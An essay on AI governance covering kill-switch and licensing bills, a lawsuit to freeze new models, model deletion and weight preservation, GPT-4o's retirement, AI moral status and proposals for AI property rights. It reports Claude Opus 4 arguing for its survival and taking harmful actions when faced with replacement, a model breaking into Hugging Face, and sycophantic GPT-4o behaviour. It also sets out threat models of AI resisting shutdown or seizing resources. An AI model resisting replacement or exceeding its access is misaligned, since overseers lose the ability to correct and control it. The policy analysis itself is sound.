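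SB 1047 would also have required developers to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. This was a good addition, because switching off a model that a hospital network or power company relies on without notice can cause some of the harm the shutdown is meant to prevent.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have since enacted focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

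In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order developers to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). SB 1047 had also required a kill switch, but it didn't give an official a similar power to order its use.

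### Three proposals to block dangerous models

Three broader federal proposals were under consideration by early December 2026, but none was law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in who tests the models and what happens if the government doesn't act.

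The FRONTIER Act requires the least of developers. The original July version would have set uniform national rules to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Representative Lori Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, relies on independent organizations to check models, and sets no binding federal safety standards. The lack of binding standards could make a blocking order hard to defend, because a company would ask which standard its model had failed.

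Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If the regulator were slow, the model would stay unreleased, whereas if the government only had the power to block a release, the model would go out unless the regulator acted. Licensing gives the government time to examine a model before customers depend on it and before anyone can download it. It also gives officials an easy way to punish a company they dislike, by not acting on its application.

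Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls the current arrangement a de facto licensing system. The administration has not published its framework, so outsiders do not know which models it covers. Under a statute, developers would at least know what they had to do, and a court would have requirements to enforce.

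Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the proposals. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Testing before internal use matters because the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so a rule requiring approval only for release would not have covered it. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models grow more capable, which would let the government prevent a dangerous model from being built instead of stopping it afterwards.

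The draft's sponsors, who include one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, describe its emergency power as a targeted one for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). That power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the act would take 18 months, so officials could stop a model before they had the evaluators and standards meant to guide that decision. The June order against Anthropic had the same problem. It would be better to start the testing first, or at least to require CAISI to review every emergency stop within days.

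As with export rules, a power to block release can stop an open-weight model only if the government uses it before publication.

### The suit to freeze new models

On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

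The suit relies on California's unfair competition law, which San Francisco's city attorney also used against websites that made fake sexual images. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the suit names five practices as unlawful, including developing artificial general intelligence and using AI systems to improve themselves. In their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI (2026) list attacks that AI agents carried out without being told to, and quote the companies' leaders at length. Dario Amodei, for example, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

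These statements make it hard for the defendants to dismiss the danger as science fiction, but believing that an activity is dangerous does not make it unlawful. Much of the harm alleged in this complaint has not happened yet, whereas the city attorney could point to pictures of real victims. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law have also had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. Nonprofits can sometimes count staff time spent responding to the practice as such a loss, but they would still have to connect it to the development of models that do not yet exist.

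A judge may also hesitate to decide national AI policy while Congress is considering bills on the subject. As of November 13, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded. If the plaintiffs won everything, the five companies would have to stop building new models, but the ban would not bind Z.ai or Moonshot or affect models already in use. The suit might do more good by forcing the companies to hand over internal safety documents, if it reaches discovery.

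### What an order leaves behind

An order to halt a service is the easiest to reverse, because the weights stay in place. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, made changes and restored it about four weeks later. Withdrawing a hosted model from the market is nearly as easy to reverse, though customers may have moved to a competitor. A developer that deletes every copy of the weights could train a replacement from the same data and code, but it would have to pay for the training again, and the new weights would not be identical.

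None of these measures automatically reaches a downloaded copy. An FTC order binds the company that agreed to it, and Article 93 binds the provider. Copyright binds everyone who holds a copy, but the copyright owner must still find each holder and act against each one.

Deletion developed first in data and copyright law because those cases have an identifiable victim, the wrong has already happened, and the company should not keep what it gained from it. Courts ordered pirated books destroyed long before anyone trained a model. The case for deleting a dangerous model usually rests on a prediction of harm, and because that prediction may be mistaken, officials should prefer a measure they can undo. Investigators may also need the weights to find out what went wrong. After the July intrusion, OpenAI encrypted the model that had broken into Hugging Face, and deleting it would have destroyed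 the best evidence.

A songwriter might persuade a German court to order a model destroyed for memorizing lyrics, but no US statute expressly lets a regulator order a model destroyed because it can help design a pathogen. A developer could also satisfy the songwriter by retraining without the lyrics and end up with a model that is just as dangerous.

There is a reasonable case for deleting some models for safety. Stored weights can be stolen, and a company under financial pressure may bring back a model it promised to leave switched off. If a model's main danger is that others might get it, a regulator should be able to order its deletion once investigators have finished with it. For most other models, encrypted storage seems better, with the key divided between the developer and a regulator so that neither can restart the model alone.

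## Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of retired models

Anthropic already stores old weights voluntarily, and no regulator shares control of the files. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on November 4, 2025, the company promised to keep the weights of every model it has released to the public. The promise also covers models put to significant internal use from then on, and it lasts at least as long as Anthropic exists.

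Retiring a model means no longer offering it to customers. Anthropic says it has to retire models because the cost of keeping them available rises roughly in proportion to the number it serves. Storing the weights is far cheaper, since even a model the size of GLM-5.2 fits on one ordinary hard drive.

Anthropic also promised to interview each model about its development and use, and to keep the transcripts with the weights. Staff ask in particular about any preferences the model has about future models, but the company doesn't promise to act on the answers. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the answers were mostly neutral about retirement but included requests for a standard interview procedure and more help for users who had grown attached to the model. Anthropic acted on both requests.

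Some of the company's reasons are practical. Some users prefer older models, and researchers want to compare them with new ones. Another reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, especially by a model with different values. It strongly favored ethical means, but took harmful actions when the scenario left no ethical options. Anthropic hopes that treating retired models better will give later ones less cause to behave this way. Its last reason, which it calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

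The safety reason is plausible but weaker than it first looks. If a model objects mainly to a successor with different values, keeping its weights on a disk does very little to address that objection. Still, storing the weights costs so little that even a small benefit would justify the promise.

### What Anthropic has done since

Anthropic retired eight models between January and November 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*. One was Opus 4, the model in those tests, which was retired on June 15. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice. Amazon's Bedrock and Google's managed service set their own dates, so a model can still run there after Anthropic retires it.

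Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the whole process, in January. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users can still chat with it and that developers can apply for access. In its interview, the model expressed interest in sharing its "musings" outside conversations with users, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter. Staff review the essays before posting them but don't edit them. The company has not committed to doing the same for other models.

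In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz praises the original promise as more than he had seen from any other lab, but says there is still no practical way to access old models. A researcher who wants to repeat an experiment on Opus 4 can't do so until Anthropic agrees to run the stored weights. The company says it hopes to make past models available to the public again at some point.

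Outsiders cannot confirm that Anthropic still has all the files. But Anthropic could prove that it kept a model much more easily than Everalbum could prove that it deleted one, because Anthropic could run the model and compare its answers with old ones.

### Buyers, creditors and courts

Anthropic made the promise on its website, but doesn't say there what would happen if someone bought the company, it went bankrupt or a court ordered it to delete a model. It is hard to see who could enforce the promise as a contract, because most customers gave nothing in return for it and a model cannot sue. The FTC can act against companies that mislead consumers, but it would have to show that the promise affected people's decisions to pay for Claude.

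A new owner of Anthropic could probably drop the promise to keep retired models' weights, and a company that bought only the weights would never have made it. In an American bankruptcy, a trustee may sell the company's property to pay its creditors. Congress has restricted sales of customers' personal data that the company had promised not to transfer, but no similar rule covers model weights. A trustee could sell old Claude models to a bidder who planned to publish them, or let them be lost if nobody would pay to store them. The promise lasts only as long as the company, so it would end when the weights most needed protection. Anthropic could fix this by depositing encrypted copies with an archive that is legally required to keep them, though thieves could target the archive too.

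A court order would override the promise, but most orders wouldn't conflict with it, because Anthropic can stop running a model, temporarily or permanently, and still keep its weights. It could have obeyed the June 2026 export order indefinitely without deleting anything. If a court ordered it to destroy a model, for example under copyright law, Anthropic could not both obey and keep its promise. Its best hope would be to persuade the judge to accept sealed storage instead.

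### GPT-4o and the calls to publish it

Anthropic's promise attracted little public attention compared with OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced that model with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. Some relied on GPT-4o as a confidant or romantic partner, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, then removed it from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026.

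One reason OpenAI (2026) gave for retiring GPT-4o was that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has so many users that this could still be hundreds of thousands of people. *Save GPT-4o*, a petition on Change.org, calls the figure skewed because ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and free users couldn't choose the older model. That objection seems fair, though it doesn't show how many people would have chosen GPT-4o if they could.

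The petition asks OpenAI to publish the weights under a noncommercial research license. In a press release, the #keep4o community asks for a text-only version, restored access and an apology. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users have been building their own substitutes. OpenAI's announcement didn't say whether it would keep, delete or release the weights. The company evidently kept them at first, because OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says the model would stay available through the API.

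Publishing the weights would give these users a companion that no company could take away. A noncommercial license would do little to limit who used it, as Meta learned with LLaMA in 2023. GPT-4o is old enough that its release would probably add little to what criminals can already do with open models. The greater danger is to individual users. Critics thought GPT-4o agreed with its users too readily, and in August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that the model had encouraged him. OpenAI disputes this. If it published the weights, it could not fix the model or take it away from someone in a similar state.

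OpenAI therefore has good reason not to publish GPT-4o's weights, but the users' complaint about power is also valid. If OpenAI deleted the weights, researchers could no longer check the many published experiments on GPT-4o. If it keeps them private, people who depend on the model have to accept whatever access OpenAI offers. Paid access with better safeguards, or a research program on OpenAI's own computers, would meet many of these needs while letting OpenAI keep the power to stop the model.

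### Whether the model has a stake

A retired model may also have an interest in what its owner decides, but nobody knows. Anthropic says it is still uncertain about Claude's moral status. It also says that a model's answers in an interview can depend on the setting and on whether the model believes the interview is real.

Starlight's *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (2026), an unfinished essay for the research group Anima Labs, uses models' statements about their own retirement as evidence. Older Claude models expressed strong aversion to being retired, and newer ones expressed much less. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic in ways that damage them.

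Anthropic says it deals with this behavior partly by training models to respond to such situations more positively, so the newer models may simply have learned to give calmer answers, whatever is or isn't going on inside them. The older models' distress is equally hard to interpret, because they learned from a great deal of human writing about death. Whoever holds the weights can change what a model says it wants, so its statements are poor evidence of its interests, whether they sound calm or distressed. This is a reason to keep the weights, since researchers with better methods might one day be able to examine them and determine what those interests are, if there are any.

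### The case for letting AI own things

Since the law treats a model as something a company owns, a model can't own anything itself. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that this will make advanced AI more dangerous. They would give some AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue those who wrong them, as corporations already can. Their proposal concerns systems that are at least as capable as people, can carry out long plans, and have goals that partly conflict with ours.

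A company has a strong reason to replace an AI system whose goals only partly match its own. For example, a system whose goals overlap with the company's by 80% is worth much more to it than one with an overlap of 40%. A system that foresees being replaced has reason to resist, which gives people more reason to shut it down quickly. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace.

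Threatening the system with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects its owner to switch it off. They think a simple right not to be shut down wouldn't help much either, because it would benefit the AI only at people's expense, and people could cancel it whenever it became inconvenient.

Trade is different because both sides gain. An AI might supply a cancer cure in exchange for computing power to use for its own goals. A court could enforce each bargain, but it could not enforce a grand treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other. As the bargains added up, each side would have more to lose from a fight. If an AI owned property, a court could also take it away, so fines and other penalties could deter the AI.

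In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% on average, so both would do better by splitting everything in half.

Salib and Goldstein also argue that trade could last even if AI became better than people at everything. An AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because human workers don't use up chips. The argument fails if the AI is short of something people need to live, such as energy. They admit that such an AI would do better to take the power supply for itself. This is a serious gap, given how much electricity data centers already need.

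### Objections to the proposal

A model with money would be harder to stop, because it could rent computers, hire lawyers and pay people to take its side. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI might trade peacefully only until it was strong enough to win a conflict easily, in which case giving it rights would delay the conflict and make it worse. They would therefore deny AI systems any right to copy or improve themselves, or to keep their activities private. Regulators could also require these systems to record how they use computing power and to hand over copies of their weights.

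These limits work only if regulators can catch violations, and regulators already struggle to find out who has a copy of an ordinary open-weight model. The proposal also has some internal tension. Salib and Goldstein reassure readers that people would override AI rights after a frightening attack, yet they reject a bare right against shutdown because people couldn't be trusted to honor it. They can reply that people who profit from trade have a reason to keep their word, but a company that has just found a dangerous flaw may decide that safety matters more than the profits.

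In their proposal, Salib and Goldstein want people to keep an emergency shutdown system for AI, even an unreliable one, because AIs would then have more to lose by attacking humans.

It is also unclear what exactly would own the property, since a company can run thousands of copies of the same weights, and anyone who holds them can fine-tune their own copy. If Anthropic could train a model to want to give its earnings to Anthropic, the model's property rights would be worth nothing. Preventing that would require limiting the company's right to change the model, which the company also needs to correct dangerous behavior.

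Salib and Goldstein try to avoid the question of moral status by defending AI rights only as a way to protect people. If AI systems have no experiences, people can withdraw these rights whenever the rights stop being useful, but if the systems have experiences, denying them privacy or overriding their rights in an emergency might wrong them. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their analysis doesn't settle what people might owe to AI.

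Their account of why a capable AI might resist its owner is persuasive, and Anthropic's tests fit it. But the benefits of legal rights depend on a theoretical model that nobody has tested, while some loss of control would begin immediately. A developer could learn at less risk by giving a model a small, revocable budget. Anthropic says it is exploring ways for past models to pursue their interests, which could include a budget like this.

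### States that rule out AI personhood

By contrast, several American states have passed laws against recognizing AI as a legal person. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). In April 2026, Tennessee passed a law that excludes AI, software and any kind of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code (FastDemocracy, 2025).

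Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2. Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would", according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The bill does not appear to have become law. High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (June 2026) names an act on AI in schools as one of the state's few AI laws.

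Ohio's House Bill 469 goes further by declaring that no AI system is conscious. *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition* reports that the bill would also bar AI from being a spouse, a manager or a property owner. It was still in a House committee in March 2026, according to the Ohio Legislature's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*. In June, The Regulatory Review listed bills in Missouri, South Carolina, Washington and Tennessee as pending, but Tennessee's had become law two months earlier, so some of the others may have changed status too.

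Some of these measures have little to do with AI. Washington's bill, which covers AI along with weather and atmospheric gases, came three months after voters in Everett gave legal rights to a river. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for legal rights for animals, has challenged Utah's law in court, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. The case was pending in June.

The best argument for these laws is that if a model could be a legal person, a company might blame the model for an accident and leave the victims to sue something with no money. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would need a rule against that. It would also need states to change their laws, because contracts, property and injury claims are mostly governed by state law.

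Tony Rost, who runs an organization called The Harder Problem, objects in his Regulatory Review essay that the laws permanently settle an open scientific question. He cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI would have some inner experience within a decade. "Permanently" is too strong, since a legislature can repeal its own laws. But legislators rarely revisit a law without a reason. Rost suggests having the laws expire after ten years, which would give legislators a reason while keeping companies liable in the meantime. A state can also deny AI personhood without declaring, as Ohio's bill does, that no AI is conscious. Accident victims need to know whom to sue, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the model feels anything.
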